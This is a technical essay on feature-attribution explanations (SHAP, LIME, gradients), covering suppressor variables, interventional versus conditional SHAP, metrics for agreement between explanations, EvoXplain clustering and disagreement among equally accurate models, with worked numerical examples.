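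SHAP values have the same problem. Suppose that $d$ is −2, 0 or 2 with equal probability, and consider a case with $y=-1$ and $d=2$, so $x_1=1$ and $x_2=2$. Interventional SHAP multiplies each weight by the feature's distance from its average of zero, which gives 1 for $x_1$ and −2 for $x_2$, so the suppressor gets the larger share in magnitude. For conditional SHAP, revealing either feature first leaves the expected output at zero, because $x_1=1$ is equally likely whether $y$ is 1 or −1, and $x_2$ carries no information about $y$. The expected output drops to −1 only once both features are revealed, so each feature gets −½.

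Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, derived the attributions for a similar problem with normally distributed noise. Gradients, LIME and both versions of SHAP assigned importance to the suppressor. So did two common tests of faithfulness, which remove or shuffle a feature and measure the loss of accuracy, because the model predicts less accurately without $x_2$. Selecting only the top-ranked features may not exclude the suppressor, because its weight can be larger than the informative feature's. The ratio of the suppressor's weight to the informative feature's equals the correlation between their noise times the ratio of the informative feature's noise level to the suppressor's. With a correlation of 0.8 and three times as much noise in the informative feature, the suppressor's weight is 2.4 times as large.

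This line of criticism began in brain imaging, with *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (2014). Researchers in that field train decoders, models that infer what a person is perceiving or doing from activity at many points in the brain, and often read the weights as a map of where the information is. *Interpreting Encoding and Decoding Models* (2018) explains that a point's weight reflects its contribution given the rest of the model. A point can get a large weight without carrying any information, and an informative point can get no weight if other points suffice. This matters to a surgeon who needs to know where a function originates to decide which tissue to remove.

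### What follows from suppressors

Haufe and colleagues propose a minimum requirement, the statistical association property, under which a method may credit a feature only if the feature is associated with the outcome. Most popular methods fail this requirement. The researchers conclude that such methods cannot, on their own, serve most of the purposes people use them for, including checking a model against expert knowledge, making scientific discoveries and choosing what to change in the world.

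Their examples show how an expert could misread a faithful explanation. A disease may be related to blood pressure but not to age, while normal blood pressure rises with age. A good model then corrects the blood pressure reading for age, and a doctor who sees age in the explanation may reject the model or wrongly conclude that age matters for the disease. A hiring model that puts weight on a protected attribute may be discriminating, or it may be correcting another measurement for a distortion related to that attribute. Simple, readable models have the same problem, since the perfect model in the example above is just a subtraction.

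Haufe and colleagues doubt that a model like $x_1-x_2$ "uses" the suppressor $x_2$. Its output always equals $y$, so the output is independent of $x_2$. If the disturbance changed in the world, both features would change together and the output would stay the same. But if the sensor that records $x_2$ failed, the output would change, and anyone maintaining the system would want to know that. An explanation that credits $x_2$ correctly describes how the output depends on the recorded inputs, but it is a mistake to read that credit as a fact about the outcome.

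Some methods do give the suppressor a score of zero. One, called Pattern, replaces each weight with the covariance between the feature and the model's output, a measure of how much they vary together. In the example, it gives 1 to $x_1$ and 0 to $x_2$. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) addresses the same problem in more flexible models.

The strongest objection to requiring each important feature to be associated with the outcome by itself is that some features matter only in combination. Suppose $x_1$ and $x_2$ are two fair coin tosses, coded as 1 and −1, and the outcome is their product. Neither toss alone gives any information about the outcome, but together they determine it. A method with the association property would have to give both tosses zero importance. *cc-Shapley* makes this objection, though it codes the tosses as 0 and 1,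 which makes each toss informative by itself. Wilming and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis leaves out interactions and that real suppressors are seldom completely unrelated to the outcome.

Another objection comes from practice. Mindful Modeler's *Should we stop interpreting ML models because XAI methods are imperfect?* reports anecdotally that different interpretation methods have usually given a fairly coherent picture of a model, even with correlated features. This offers some reassurance about the model but none about suppressors, because gradients, LIME and SHAP would all credit $x_2$.

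### How to fill in a missing feature

Much of the argument over SHAP concerns how to treat features that have not yet been revealed. Suppose a model is $f=x_1$ and does not use $x_2$, an exact copy of $x_1$. Both features average 0, and both are 1 in the case to explain. Interventional SHAP, also called marginal SHAP, assigns them (1, 0), since changing $x_2$ never changes the output. Conditional SHAP assigns them (½, ½), since revealing either feature first also reveals the value of the other.

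Supporters of the interventional version appeal to the Dummy axiom, which requires an attribution of zero for any feature that never affects the output. Critics reply that it runs the model on impossible inputs, such as $x_1=1$ with $x_2=0$. The danger is easy to see with another model:

$$g=101x_1-100x_2$$

$g$ equals $f$ on every input that can occur. But its interventional SHAP values are 101 and −100, which depend entirely on how $g$ behaves on inputs that cannot occur. Its conditional SHAP values are still ½ and ½.

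Chen and colleagues argue that the choice between interventional and conditional SHAP values depends on the purpose. They prefer interventional values for most purposes but see a use for conditional ones in detecting bias, because these can credit a sensitive feature that the modeler left out but the model recovers from other features. They add that a simple check of correlations would also reveal this. For finding genes, they show that changing the model can have much the same effect as changing the explanation. The Elastic Net, a method related to the Lasso, spreads weight over correlated genes during training, so even interventional SHAP values divide the credit among them.

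Neither version shows which feature causes the outcome. The causally correct answer is (0, 1) if $x_2$ is the cause and $x_1$ is only a copy of it, and (1, 0) if $x_1$ is the cause. The data are the same in both cases, so no way of averaging over the data can distinguish the cases. Causal versions of SHAP need a causal diagram from outside the data.

De Marchi and colleagues recommend retraining the model without each missing feature instead of filling in a value. They argue that filling in values always makes a feature look important if the model relies on it, even when an equally good model could do without it. Retraining can correct that error, but it measures whether a feature is needed for prediction. In the suppressor example, any model without $x_2$ predicts worse, so retraining still counts $x_2$ as important.

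### When SHAP ranks the wrong feature first

SHAP can also mislead about the model itself when the features are independent and the two versions coincide. Xuanxiang Huang and Joao Marques-Silva proved this in *On the failings of Shapley values for explainability* (2024). They call a feature relevant to a prediction if its value belongs to some minimal set of feature values that guarantees the prediction. They showed that SHAP can give zero to a relevant feature and a nonzero value to an irrelevant one.

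A model with two yes-or-no features is enough to produce both errors. Its score is 1 whenever $x_1=1$. When $x_1=0$, the score is 4 if $x_2=0$ and 0 if $x_2=1$. All four combinations are equally common, so the average score is 1.5. For a case with $x_1=1$ and $x_2=1$, the first feature alone guarantees the score of 1, and changing the second would make no difference. The SHAP calculation goes as follows:

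| Order | Change from $x_1$ | Change from $x_2$ |
|---|---:|---:|
| $x_1$ first | 1.5 to 1: −0.5 | None: 0 |
| $x_2$ first | 0.5 to 1: +0.5 | 1.5 to 0.5: −1 |
| Average (SHAP value) | 0 | −0.5 |

The explanation gives all the credit to $x_2$, which cannot change this score, and none to $x_1$, which fixes it. The arithmetic is correct. $x_2$ gets credit because, when it comes first, the calculation averages over cases with $x_1=0$, where $x_2$ matters a great deal. Those cases are irrelevant to a user who wants to know what determined this one score.

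### Checking explanations against a known truth

Nobody knows the true effect of every feature in real data, so researchers test explanations on simulated data. Wang and colleagues varied four factors at three levels each: the number of features, the correlation between them, the number of curved effects, and the number of interactions. They created a dataset of 5,000 cases for each of the 81 combinations, chose the best model for it from several families, and explained that model with SHAP and LIME.

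They scored the explanations on direction and strength. For direction, they changed one feature slightly and checked whether its attribution moved the same way as the true outcome. For strength, they compared the ranking of features with the ranking that the same method gave when applied to the true formula, where a score of 1 means perfect agreement. Average scores were high for both methods, but in the worst datasets SHAP's strength score and LIME's direction score fell to about 0.5. For direction, 0.5 is no better than chance.

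A rise of five percentage points in test accuracy was associated with a rise of about 0.10 in SHAP's direction score, but accurate models still ranked features differently. Wang and colleagues compared the ten best models for each dataset, all with accuracies within 3 percent of one another. In an extreme case, a feature in a 20-feature dataset ranked first in one model and 11th in another. On average, a feature's rank varied by about a tenth of the number of features. Correlation between features harmed the explanations most. Averaging the attributions of the ten models improved SHAP's direction scores but did not eliminate the bad cases.

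In the simulations, the more the ten models agreed on their SHAP rankings, the closer those rankings tended to be to the truth, with a correlation of 0.79 for strength and 0.33 for direction. Agreement between the models' predictions was a poor guide to whether the strength rankings were right, with a correlation of only 0.09. But the simulations were favorable to the explanations, because the outcome depended only on noise and on features in the dataset. If income is missing from the bank's records, every good model may agree that the credit score is important, but their agreement would not make it a cause.

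A simpler simulation appears in Li (2026), in *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful*. It generates 10,000 credit scores from a fixed formula:

score = 850 + 2.5 × history − 15 × inquiries − 4 × delinquencies − 100 × utilization

The four features are independent and evenly spread over their ranges. A feature's true importance is the size of its weight times its average distance from the mean. For inquiries, which run from 0 to 10, that is 15 × 2.5, or 37.5. Li trained five kinds of model with low error and compared their SHAP values with the truth:

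| Feature | True formula | Random forest | Support vector machine | Multilayer perceptron | Convolutional network | Recurrent network |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| History | 31.25 | 29.6 | 27.7 | 30.5 | 35.4 | 31.4 |
| Inquiries | 37.5 | 35.8 | 35.6 | 36.5 | 37.8 | 41.8 |
| Delinquencies | 24 | 22.4 | 22.9 | 23.4 | 25.4 | 22.1 |
| Utilization | 25 | 24 | 22.7 | 23.8 | 22.6 | 23.7 |

Li takes the differences as evidence that finite data cannot show which explanation is true. The table supports this only weakly, because all five models rank inquiries first and history second. Only the last two features swap places, in two of the models, and their true importance differs by one point. With independent features and a simple formula, more data should make the models agree. More data would not help if one feature were an exact copy of another or if a cause were unmeasured.

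### Finding a shortcut nobody suspected

A main reason to want a faithful explanation is that it might expose a shortcut, as LIME did with the word "Posting" in the newsgroup classifier. Adebayo and colleagues tested whether this works when the user doesn't know what to look for. They used X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs, and altered the training images of one class by adding a hospital tag, adding stripes or blurring the background. In the hand X-rays, for example, the tag appeared only on images of children before puberty. They kept a model as a faulty example if making the same change to other images led it to predict the altered class more than 85 percent of the time. Normal models predicted that class less than 10 percent of the time when given the changed images.

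The researchers then compared saliency maps from four methods, using a similarity score that equals 1 for identical images. On images with the tag, the faulty hand model's maps resembled an ideal map of the tag alone, with scores from 0.65 to 0.81. But the maps of a normal model, which did not rely on the tag, also scored 0.46 to 0.61, so a user could easily conclude that a sound model was faulty. On images without the tag, three of the four methods gave clearly different maps for the faulty and normal models, with similarities of 0.35 to 0.39. But those maps could not highlight a tag that was not in the image, and a user with only one model would have nothing to compare them with. The blurred background was hard to detect even for someone looking for it.

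They also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, to rate from 1 to 5 whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. Among people who did not know about possible shortcuts, the faulty model's median rating was 4 without an explanation and 3 with any of three kinds of explanation. The explanations made people more cautious, but not enough to reject the model. Among people who did know about possible shortcuts, only those who used TCAV rejected it, with a median rating of 2. TCAV measures how strongly a prediction depends on a concept that the user names, so it works only for shortcuts that somebody has already thought of.

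Even a correct highlight needs further investigation. *Feature salience* (2026) points out that an explanation may highlight a watermark because the model uses it as a suppressor, to remove the watermark's effect from the rest of the image. Attributions alone cannot distinguish this from a shortcut. Checking the training data can help, because a shortcut must be associated with the label, while a pure suppressor is not.

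### When an attribution has a causal reading

Cheng and colleagues worked out conditions under which a model's behavior does identify causes. They switch a yes-or-no feature from 0 to 1, leave the other features as they are, and average the change in the predicted probability over many cases. In a weighted sum, this average is simply the feature's weight. They prove that it differs from zero exactly for the direct causes of the outcome, provided that:

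- the data contain every variable in the causal system;
- no feature is an effect of the outcome, directly or through other variables;
- the model gives the exact probability of the outcome for every combination of features;
- features are independent in the data only where the causal diagram implies it, and not because effects happen to cancel out.

The second condition rules out glucose as a predictor of diabetes, and with it the suppressor. Checking this condition requires much less knowledge than drawing a full causal diagram. A biologist predicting the production of a protein from gene activity knows that the genes act first, even if nobody knows how they affect one another. The third condition is much stronger than high accuracy. Weight can be shifted between predictors that are near-copies of each other with almost no loss of accuracy, so a good test score is little evidence that the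 weights are right.

The result covers only direct causes. If job loss leads to default solely by making people miss payments, a model that includes missed payments will show no effect of job loss, although preventing job losses would prevent defaults. The average change can also be zero when a direct cause raises the risk for some people and lowers it equally for others, so it is safer to look at the individual changes too.

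The first condition rarely holds in practice. Cheng and colleagues show that when a direct cause is missing, its proxies get nonzero effects, and so can features that merely influence a proxy, such as age in the blood pressure example. They remove some of these false causes by dropping any feature that is independent of the outcome, the same check Haufe and colleagues propose. Proxies pass this check. The credit score would pass because it is associated with default, and only someone who knows how incomes and credit scores come about could tell the bank that raising the score would not help anyone repay.

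## How agreement between explanations is measured

Checking whether two models' explanations agree takes less knowledge than checking whether the reasons they list are causes. It requires only the two explanations and a rule for comparing them, not an understanding of what determines incomes or credit scores. Researchers use several such rules, which can produce very different results for the same pair of explanations.

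### Four scores and a worked example

Suppose two models, P and Q, give a loan applicant the same risk score, 12 points above average. Their SHAP values for her are below, where tenure is how long she has held her job. Features are ranked by the size of their values, ignoring sign.

| Feature | SHAP value in P | Rank in P | SHAP value in Q | Rank in Q | Squared difference in rank |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
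| Income | 12 | 1 | 8 | 2 | 1 |
| Debt | 9 | 2 | 11 | 1 | 1 |
| Age | −5 | 3 | 2 | 5 | 4 |
| Tenure | −3 | 4 | −3 | 4 | 0 |
| Region | −1 | 5 | −6 | 3 | 4 |

Let $T_P$ and $T_Q$ be the sets of the $k$ highest-ranked features in each model, and let $r_P(i)$ and $r_Q(i)$ be the ranks of feature $i$. Three common scores look only at the top $k$:

- **Top-k overlap** is the share of top features that the two explanations have in common: $|T_P\cap T_Q|/k$.
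- **Rank agreement** counts a shared feature only if it has the same rank in both: $|\{i\in T_P\cap T_Q: r_P(i)=r_Q(i)\}|/k$.
- **Sign agreement** counts a shared feature only if it pushes the score the same way in both: $|\{i\in T_P\cap T_Q: \operatorname{sign}_P(i)=\operatorname{sign}_Q(i)\}|/k$.

Spearman correlation uses the ranks of all $n$ features. It is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones, and without ties it equals

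$$1-\frac{6\sum_i\,(r_P(i)-r_Q(i))^2}{n(n^2-1)}=1-\frac{6\times 10}{5\times 24}=0.5$$

The other three scores depend heavily on $k$:

| $k$ | Top-k overlap | Rank agreement | Sign agreement | Average overlap of two random rankings |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 1 |

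Both models have income and debt as their two most important features, but they rank them in opposite order. Their agreement is therefore perfect when measured on the top two features and zero when measured on the top feature alone. If an applicant asks for the main reason, one bank will say income and the other will say debt, regardless of the Spearman correlation between the rankings.

The last column shows that an overlap of two thirds means little here. Two random rankings of $n$ features share $k/n$ of their top $k$ on average. With five features, 70 percent of random pairs share at least two of their top three. Spearman correlation averages zero for random rankings, but with five features it reaches 0.5 by chance about 23 percent of the time. A published overlap of 0.7 could therefore be strong agreement if the features are 1,000 genes, but no more than chance if they are seven facts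 about a defendant.

### Where the scores came from

Krishna and colleagues built their scores to compare different explanation methods applied to one model, and took the definitions from their interviews with 25 data scientists. Of these, 21 called the set of top features the most critical information, 19 looked at signs, and 18 looked at the order of the top features. All but one thought raw values from different methods were not comparable, so the scores use only ranks and signs. But SHAP values from two models with the same output scale are comparable, and scoring them by rank loses useful information.

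The researchers then compared six methods on tables, text and images. For a neural network trained on the COMPAS data, they found that top-k overlap was somewhat higher than rank agreement. But they used the top five of seven features, where random rankings have an average overlap of 71 percent and an average rank agreement of only 14 percent, so chance alone would make overlap higher. The results for images depended on the unit of comparison. LIME and a version of SHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 when they scored whole regions, while two gradient methods that scored single pixels had a correlation of 0.001.

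In a separate study, Krishna and colleagues showed 25 researchers and practitioners pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. Participants chose SHAP in 67 percent of the disagreements where it was an option, and the gradient multiplied by the input in 7 percent. About a third of their reasons concerned a method's theory or how recently it had appeared, and another third were based on intuition about which features should matter, which is a judgment of plausibility. Fourteen participants had encountered such conflicts in their own work. Seven had a personal rule for choosing a method, five had no way to decide, and two proposed measuring faithfulness.

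### What a low score can mean

A low agreement score between two models can come from the explanation method as well as from the models. SHAP usually fills in missing features from a random sample of cases, so a new sample can change the explanation of an unchanged model. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) separates the two sources by using one random seed to train the model and another to draw the sample. Varying only the second seed shows how much disagreement the explanation method produces by itself, which any study of explanation stability needs as a baseline.

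The models' predictions can also differ, and then their explanations should differ too. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) therefore compares attributions only for cases where both models predict the same class. It treats low agreement as evidence that the models decide on a different basis, not as proof that they implement different causal mechanisms. That caution is wise, because the models $x_1$ and $101x_1-100x_2$ had very different interventional SHAP values even though they give the same output whenever $x_2$ copies $x_1$.

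### EvoXplain

Scores for pairs become unwieldy with many models, since 100 models make 4,950 pairs. An average over all the pairs also cannot distinguish a general scatter from two camps that each agree internally. Bensmail (2026), in *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels*, describes the current form of EvoXplain, a method for examining all the explanations together. The method has changed a good deal during its development. In the version of January 2026, it worked as follows:

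1. Train many models with the same procedure, varying the random seed or a setting.
2. Compute a vector of SHAP values, $e_r$, for each model $r$.
3. Centre the vectors by subtracting their average, $\bar e$.
4. Normalise each result by dividing it by its length, so that only its direction remains:

$$z_r=\frac{e_r-\bar e}{\|e_r-\bar e\|}$$

5. Cluster the results with k-means, which sorts points into $k$ groups around $k$ centers. To choose $k$, compute the silhouette, which compares each point's distance to its own group with its distance to the nearest other group. The silhouette is close to 1 for tight, well-separated groups. If it falls below a threshold for every $k$, report a single cluster.
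6. Compute the entropy of the cluster sizes. If $w_j$ is the share of models in cluster $j$, the normalised entropy is

$$H=-\frac{1}{\ln k}\sum_j w_j\ln w_j$$

The entropy is 1 if the clusters are equally large, close to 0 if one cluster holds nearly every model, and 0 if there is only one cluster.

In the January version, Bensmail applied these steps to logistic regressions and random forests. On both the breast cancer data and COMPAS, accurate models of the same family fell into several clusters, which were more even in size for breast cancer. For the random forests trained on one split of the breast cancer data, the average explanation lay outside the dense regions. Bensmail called such an average a "ghost explanation" because it matches none of the trained models.

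The logistic regressions differed in a setting called $C$. A low $C$ means strong regularisation, a penalty that keeps the weights small. With $C$ fixed, all the explanations fell into one cluster because training on the same data always produces the same weights. A control on synthetic data with uncorrelated features also gave one cluster with $C$ fixed and several when $C$ varied. Bensmail concluded that the clusters came from the choice of settings, not randomness in training.

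A later version studied neural networks and found one cluster on the breast cancer data but two on Adult Income, a set of census records. The entropy on Adult Income was between 0.925 and 0.977, which means the smaller cluster held between 34% and 41% of the networks. Two networks from different clusters both gave the same person a probability of 0.500, but capital gains counted strongly against the predicted outcome in one and only weakly in the other.

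### How centring can create clusters

Steps 3 and 4 can produce two clusters from explanations that have none. Suppose six models of the bank's customers shift credit gradually from missed payments to card use:

| SHAP values (missed payments, card use) | After subtracting the average (15, 15) | After dividing by length |
|---|---|---|
| (20, 10) | (5, −5) | (0.71, −0.71) |
| (18, 12) | (3, −3) | (0.71, −0.71) |
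| (16, 14) | (1, −1) | (0.71, −0.71) |
| (14, 16) | (−1, 1) | (−0.71, 0.71) |
| (12, 18) | (−3, 3) | (−0.71, 0.71) |
| (10, 20) | (−5, 5) | (−0.71, 0.71) |

The original explanations are evenly spaced along a line, but after step 4 only two points remain, opposite each other. The silhouette is a perfect 1 and the entropy is also 1, so EvoXplain would report two equally common and distinct explanations. The third and fourth models, which are nearly identical, end up in opposite clusters, while the first and third become indistinguishable. The same thing happens to any vectors spread along a line, because subtracting their average leaves each one pointing one way or the other along that line.

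The two steps can produce opposite points even when the models agree on proportions. If four explanations are (2, 1), (4, 2), (6, 3) and (8, 4), missed payments get twice the credit of card use in every one. Their average is (5, 2.5), and the two steps again leave two opposite points. This may be what happened in the synthetic control. When features are uncorrelated and have the same spread, stronger regularisation tends to shrink all the weights by about the same factor. Varying $C$ would then change the length of the explanations but hardly their direction, and the centring would split the long and short explanations into two clusters. The control can't rule this out because it compares the result only with a fixed $C$, where there is nothing to cluster.

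The January version does not test whether the normalisation creates clusters. It argues that the clusters cannot be slices of a gradual drift because some had nearly the same average $C$. But a cluster with the lowest and highest values of $C$ can have the same average as one with the values in between. The solver is deterministic, so one value of $C$ can produce explanations in both clusters only if something else also changes, such as the split of the data.

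The later version compared cluster centers from five splits of the Adult Income data and found that their absolute cosine similarity was usually above 0.90. (Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors with the same direction and −1 for opposite ones.) This is good evidence that the networks vary in a similar way each time, but it doesn't show that they form two separate groups, because a continuous line of variation would recur just as reliably.

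The October 2026 version largely answers the objection. It compares explanations by cosine similarity in their original space, without centring, so (2, 1) and (8, 4) count as identical. It describes the explanations of logistic regressions as a continuous path with a fairly narrow transition, and does not claim that they form separate groups. It also measures coherence, the length of the average of the normalised vectors, which is 1 if all of them point the same way. For the six explanations in the table, coherence is 0.98.

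The clustering step can still suggest separate groups where none exist. Points spread evenly along a line have a silhouette score of about 0.63 when k-means splits them into two groups, far above the threshold of 0.15. Bensmail therefore reports the score for every number of clusters, and treats nearly equal scores as a sign that k-means is dividing continuous data. The evenly spread points would show this pattern, with scores of 0.59 for three groups and 0.57 for four.

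### What an averaged list leaves out

Comparing the top-ranked features can show that a setting changes the explanation, without any clustering. Bensmail trained 10,000 logistic regressions to tell tumors from normal tissue by the activity of 1,000 genes, using 100 values of the regularisation setting $C$ on each of 100 splits of the data. Models at the two ends of the range of $C$ differed in accuracy by only 0.21 percentage points. The gene HMGCS2 was among the top 50 for strongly regularised models in 73 of the splits, but was not in the top 50 for weakly regularised models in any split.

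Researchers often average explanations over a range of settings and publish the top genes. To find out what such a list describes, Bensmail takes its overlap with the top genes of each model that went into the average, and keeps the largest value:

$$\max_i\frac{|L\cap T_i|}{|L|}$$

Here $L$ is the published list and $T_i$ is the top list of model $i$. In simulations of this practice, the average list of 50 genes shared 41 with a single model. Which model it matched depended on where the researcher had centered the range of settings, with a Spearman correlation of 0.92. HMGCS2 appeared in none of 50 simulated lists from a conventional range.

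Agreement was much lower in a reconstruction of a published biomarker study. Bensmail refitted the study's model on 20 resamples of the patients and averaged the explanations to produce a list of 50 genes. The refit closest to this list had only 23 of those genes in its own top 50, and no gene on the list made the top 50 in all 20 refits. A reader of the published list could not tell which of these two situations applied.

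### Agreement on the wrong answer

Models can agree on their reasons and still be wrong about the world. If several hip-fracture models all rely on the scanner shortcut, their rankings can have a Spearman correlation of 1. Training more models on the same records would only make the consensus look stronger. Scores that rate explanations by agreement between models, such as the Explanation Reliability Score, cannot detect a shortcut that all the models share.

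Training can also produce agreement directly. Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues (2023), in *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem*, did this for explanation methods. Their procedure, PEAR, computes two explanations of each prediction during training and rewards the network when they correlate. The loss, the quantity that training makes as small as possible, is

$$L=(1-\lambda)\,\ell_{\text{task}}-\lambda\,\bigl[\mu\,s(E_1,E_2)+(1-\mu)\,p(E_1,E_2)\bigr]$$

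where $\ell_{\text{task}}$ is the ordinary prediction loss, $E_1$ and $E_2$ are the two explanations, $s$ is their Spearman correlation and $p$ is their Pearson correlation, which uses the values instead of the ranks. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much agreement counts against accuracy, and $\mu$ divides the reward between the two correlations. (The paper prints a plus sign before $\lambda$, which would reward disagreement.)

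Schwarzschild and colleagues included two explanation methods in the training loss, the input gradient and integrated gradients, which averages the gradient along a straight path from a reference input to the case. They scored agreement by the share of feature pairs that both explanations put in the same order. On California housing data, agreement between these two methods rose from 87 to 96 percent. Agreement also rose from 56 to 79 percent between two methods not used in training, LIME and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input. On a dataset about electricity prices, increasing agreement lowered accuracy by less than two percentage points.

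The researchers worried that the network might have achieved this by making its explanations meaningless. To check, they added random features to the data and counted how often one appeared among the five most important features. For LIME on the electricity data, the rate fell from 11.8 to 9.1 percent, so the explanations had not become meaningless. But the check cannot detect shortcuts, because a shortcut, unlike a random feature, predicts the label well.

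PEAR changes the model rather than the explanation methods. As $\lambda$ rose, the networks became closer to linear. Linearity alone did not account for the agreement, because an ordinary penalty on large weights made networks similarly linear but barely improved agreement. The explanations may well be faithful to the new network, but their agreement is no longer independent evidence of anything, because the training rewarded it. The same would hold for models trained to match one another's attributions.

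### Testing an explanation on its own model

Agreement scores compare explanations with each other and never run a model. Deletion-type tests of faithfulness, such as comprehensiveness, remove or reset an explanation's top features and measure how far the model's output moves. For Models A and B, which gave the same refusal, setting a feature to its average shows the difference between the two approaches:

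| Top feature in the explanations | Spearman correlation | Fall in A's score after resetting its top feature | Fall in B's score after resetting its top feature |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Missed payments for both models | 1 | 20 | 10 |
| Missed payments for A, card use for B | −1 | 20 | 20 |

The explanations in the first row agree perfectly, but Model B's is wrong, since resetting card use would have lowered the model's score by 20. In the second row, the explanations are exact opposites and both are right.

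Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set*, propose a principle they call model relativism, which says that when models reach similar predictions in different ways, a good test should favor explanations that differ too. Comparing every model's explanation with one fixed correct answer violates this principle. Some tests for images do this when they reward an explanation for highlighting the object, whether or not the model used those pixels. Using a linear model's own weights as the correct answer helps only partly, because scores based on ranks and signs treat a model with weights (0.7, 0.3) and one with weights (0.5, 0.3) alike, even though the first relies more on the first feature.

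The researchers also criticize deletion-type tests. The result depends on how the test changes a feature, and a suitable choice can make SHAP or LIME get a perfect score by definition. The changed inputs may also be unlike any real case, which a dishonest developer can exploit. In a known attack, a model uses race or gender to decide about every real person but switches to a harmless feature for the artificial inputs that SHAP or LIME creates, so the explanation names the harmless feature.

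Their alternative is AXE, which uses only real cases. It works on one case at a time:

1. Take the $n$ features that the explanation ranks highest.
2. Find the cases in the data that are most similar on those features alone.
3. Predict the model's output for the case from its outputs for these neighbors.

AXE predicts the model's output, not the true label, and its score is the share of cases it predicts correctly. An explanation can therefore score well even if the model is often wrong.

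Rawal and colleagues tried AXE on ten models built for the attack, using data on credit, reoffending and crime. For each model, they checked whether the test scored an explanation naming the protected feature above those naming a harmless decoy. AXE succeeded on all ten models. A deletion-type test that changes the most important feature failed on three, and one that changes the unimportant features and treats a small effect as good failed on seven. However, the setup suited AXE because each model used only the protected feature, so that feature was bound to predict the model's output almost perfectly.

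AXE would work less well when features are correlated. It uses only the data, the predictions and the explanations, so two models with identical predictions on the data get the same score for the same explanation. Models A and B refuse the same past customers, and either missed payments or card use is enough to predict those refusals. AXE would therefore give "card use" the top score for both models, and even for a third model that put no weight on it. A deletion-type test can distinguish these models, but only by scoring someone with three missed payments and 40 percent card use, a combination that no past customer had. The refused applicant would have that combination if she paid down her card.

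## How often accurate models disagree about their reasons

The bank's two models show that accurate models can give different reasons, but not how often they do. The largest count on real data comes from Thackshanaramana, the source of the earlier example in which one model attributes a defendant's high-risk rating mostly to prior convictions and another to age. The study covers 24 public datasets from 16 fields, including medicine, lending and criminal justice, with 4 to 856 features each.

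### 93,510 comparisons

On each dataset, Thackshanaramana trained five kinds of model with default settings: three boosted-tree programs (XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost), a random forest and logistic regression. Repeating this with three random seeds gave 360 models. Thackshanaramana kept only the 68.3 percent of test cases for which all five models predicted the same label, then computed SHAP values for every model and compared the models in pairs, with ten comparisons per case and 93,510 in all.

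The Spearman correlation was below 0.5 in 35.4 percent of the comparisons and below 0.3 in 18 percent. It averaged 0.676 between two tree models and 0.415 between a tree model and logistic regression. The averages for individual pairs show a further division among the tree models:

| | LightGBM | CatBoost | Random forest | Logistic regression |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| XGBoost | 0.734 | 0.712 | 0.612 | 0.425 |
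| LightGBM | | 0.721 | 0.587 | 0.415 |
| CatBoost | | | 0.595 | 0.412 |
| Random forest | | | | 0.398 |

The six tree pairs in the table average 0.660, slightly less than the 0.676 in the paper's text. The boosted-tree programs agree best with one another, and the random forest agrees with them less. Caraker and colleagues found the same pattern in their simulations, where random forests gave repeatable rankings that differed systematically from those of boosted trees.

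Disagreement also varied widely between datasets. The share of comparisons below 0.5 was 12.3 percent for a banknote dataset with 4 features and 61.4 percent for a text dataset with 856 features. In 76.8 percent of comparisons, the two models' top three features differed by at least one, though a swap between third and fourth place is enough to cause this. Only 8 percent of comparisons had no top-three feature in common.

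The most striking case is Adult Income, a census dataset also used in the EvoXplain experiments. Thackshanaramana compared explanations for 200 people who received the same prediction from XGBoost and logistic regression, and found that the top three features differed for 99.5 percent of them. XGBoost consistently ranked marital status, relationship and occupation highest, while logistic regression ranked education, sex and age highest. An auditor looking for sex discrimination would therefore find sex near the top of one explanation but not the other.

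That contrast may be partly due to how the data represent people. "Relationship" takes values such as husband and wife, so it largely reveals a person's sex. XGBoost's top three features are also all unordered categories, while logistic regression's top three are all numbers or have only two values. We would expect this pattern if the program had replaced each category with an arbitrary number. A tree model such as XGBoost can separate category 3 from categories 2 and 4, but a linear model can only make the prediction rise or fall steadily with the number. Giving each category its own column would let logistic regression use occupation much more effectively, and might change its reasons.

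### How interactions change the credit

Thackshanaramana traces the difference between tree and linear models to interactions, where the effect of one feature depends on the value of another. In a linear model, a feature's SHAP value is its weight times its distance from the average, so three missed payments have the same SHAP value whether the customer's card is unused or at its limit. A tree can split first on card use and then on missed payments, so the effect of missed payments can depend on card use.

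Suppose the bank measures missed payments $m$, card use $u$ and debt $d$ in standard deviations from the average, and that the three are independent. A linear model and a set of trees might learn these rules:

- Linear model: score = 30 + 15m + 10u + 17d
- Trees: score = 30 + 15m + 10u + 17d + 10mu

If the second rule is the true one, the first is the best a linear model can do, because the product $mu$ is uncorrelated with each of the three features. An applicant who is one standard deviation above average on all three scores 72 under the linear model and 82 under the trees. Both models refuse her, since both scores are above 45. The product adds 10 points only once both of its features are known, so SHAP gives 5 to each:

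| Feature | SHAP value in the linear model | SHAP value in the trees |
|---|---:|---:|
| Missed payments | 15 | 20 |
| Card use | 10 | 15 |
| Debt | 17 | 17 |

Debt is the main reason for the refusal in the linear model, but missed payments are the main reason in the tree-based model. Each explanation accurately describes its own model.

Thackshanaramana bases a theorem on this mechanism. If the true pattern contains at least one interaction, tree models agree with one another more than they agree with linear models, and the gap stays above zero however much data there is. In outline, the proof is that more data brings all tree models closer to the true pattern, and therefore to the same SHAP values. Linear models approach the best straight-line approximation, which omits the interaction and so ranks the features differently in some cases.

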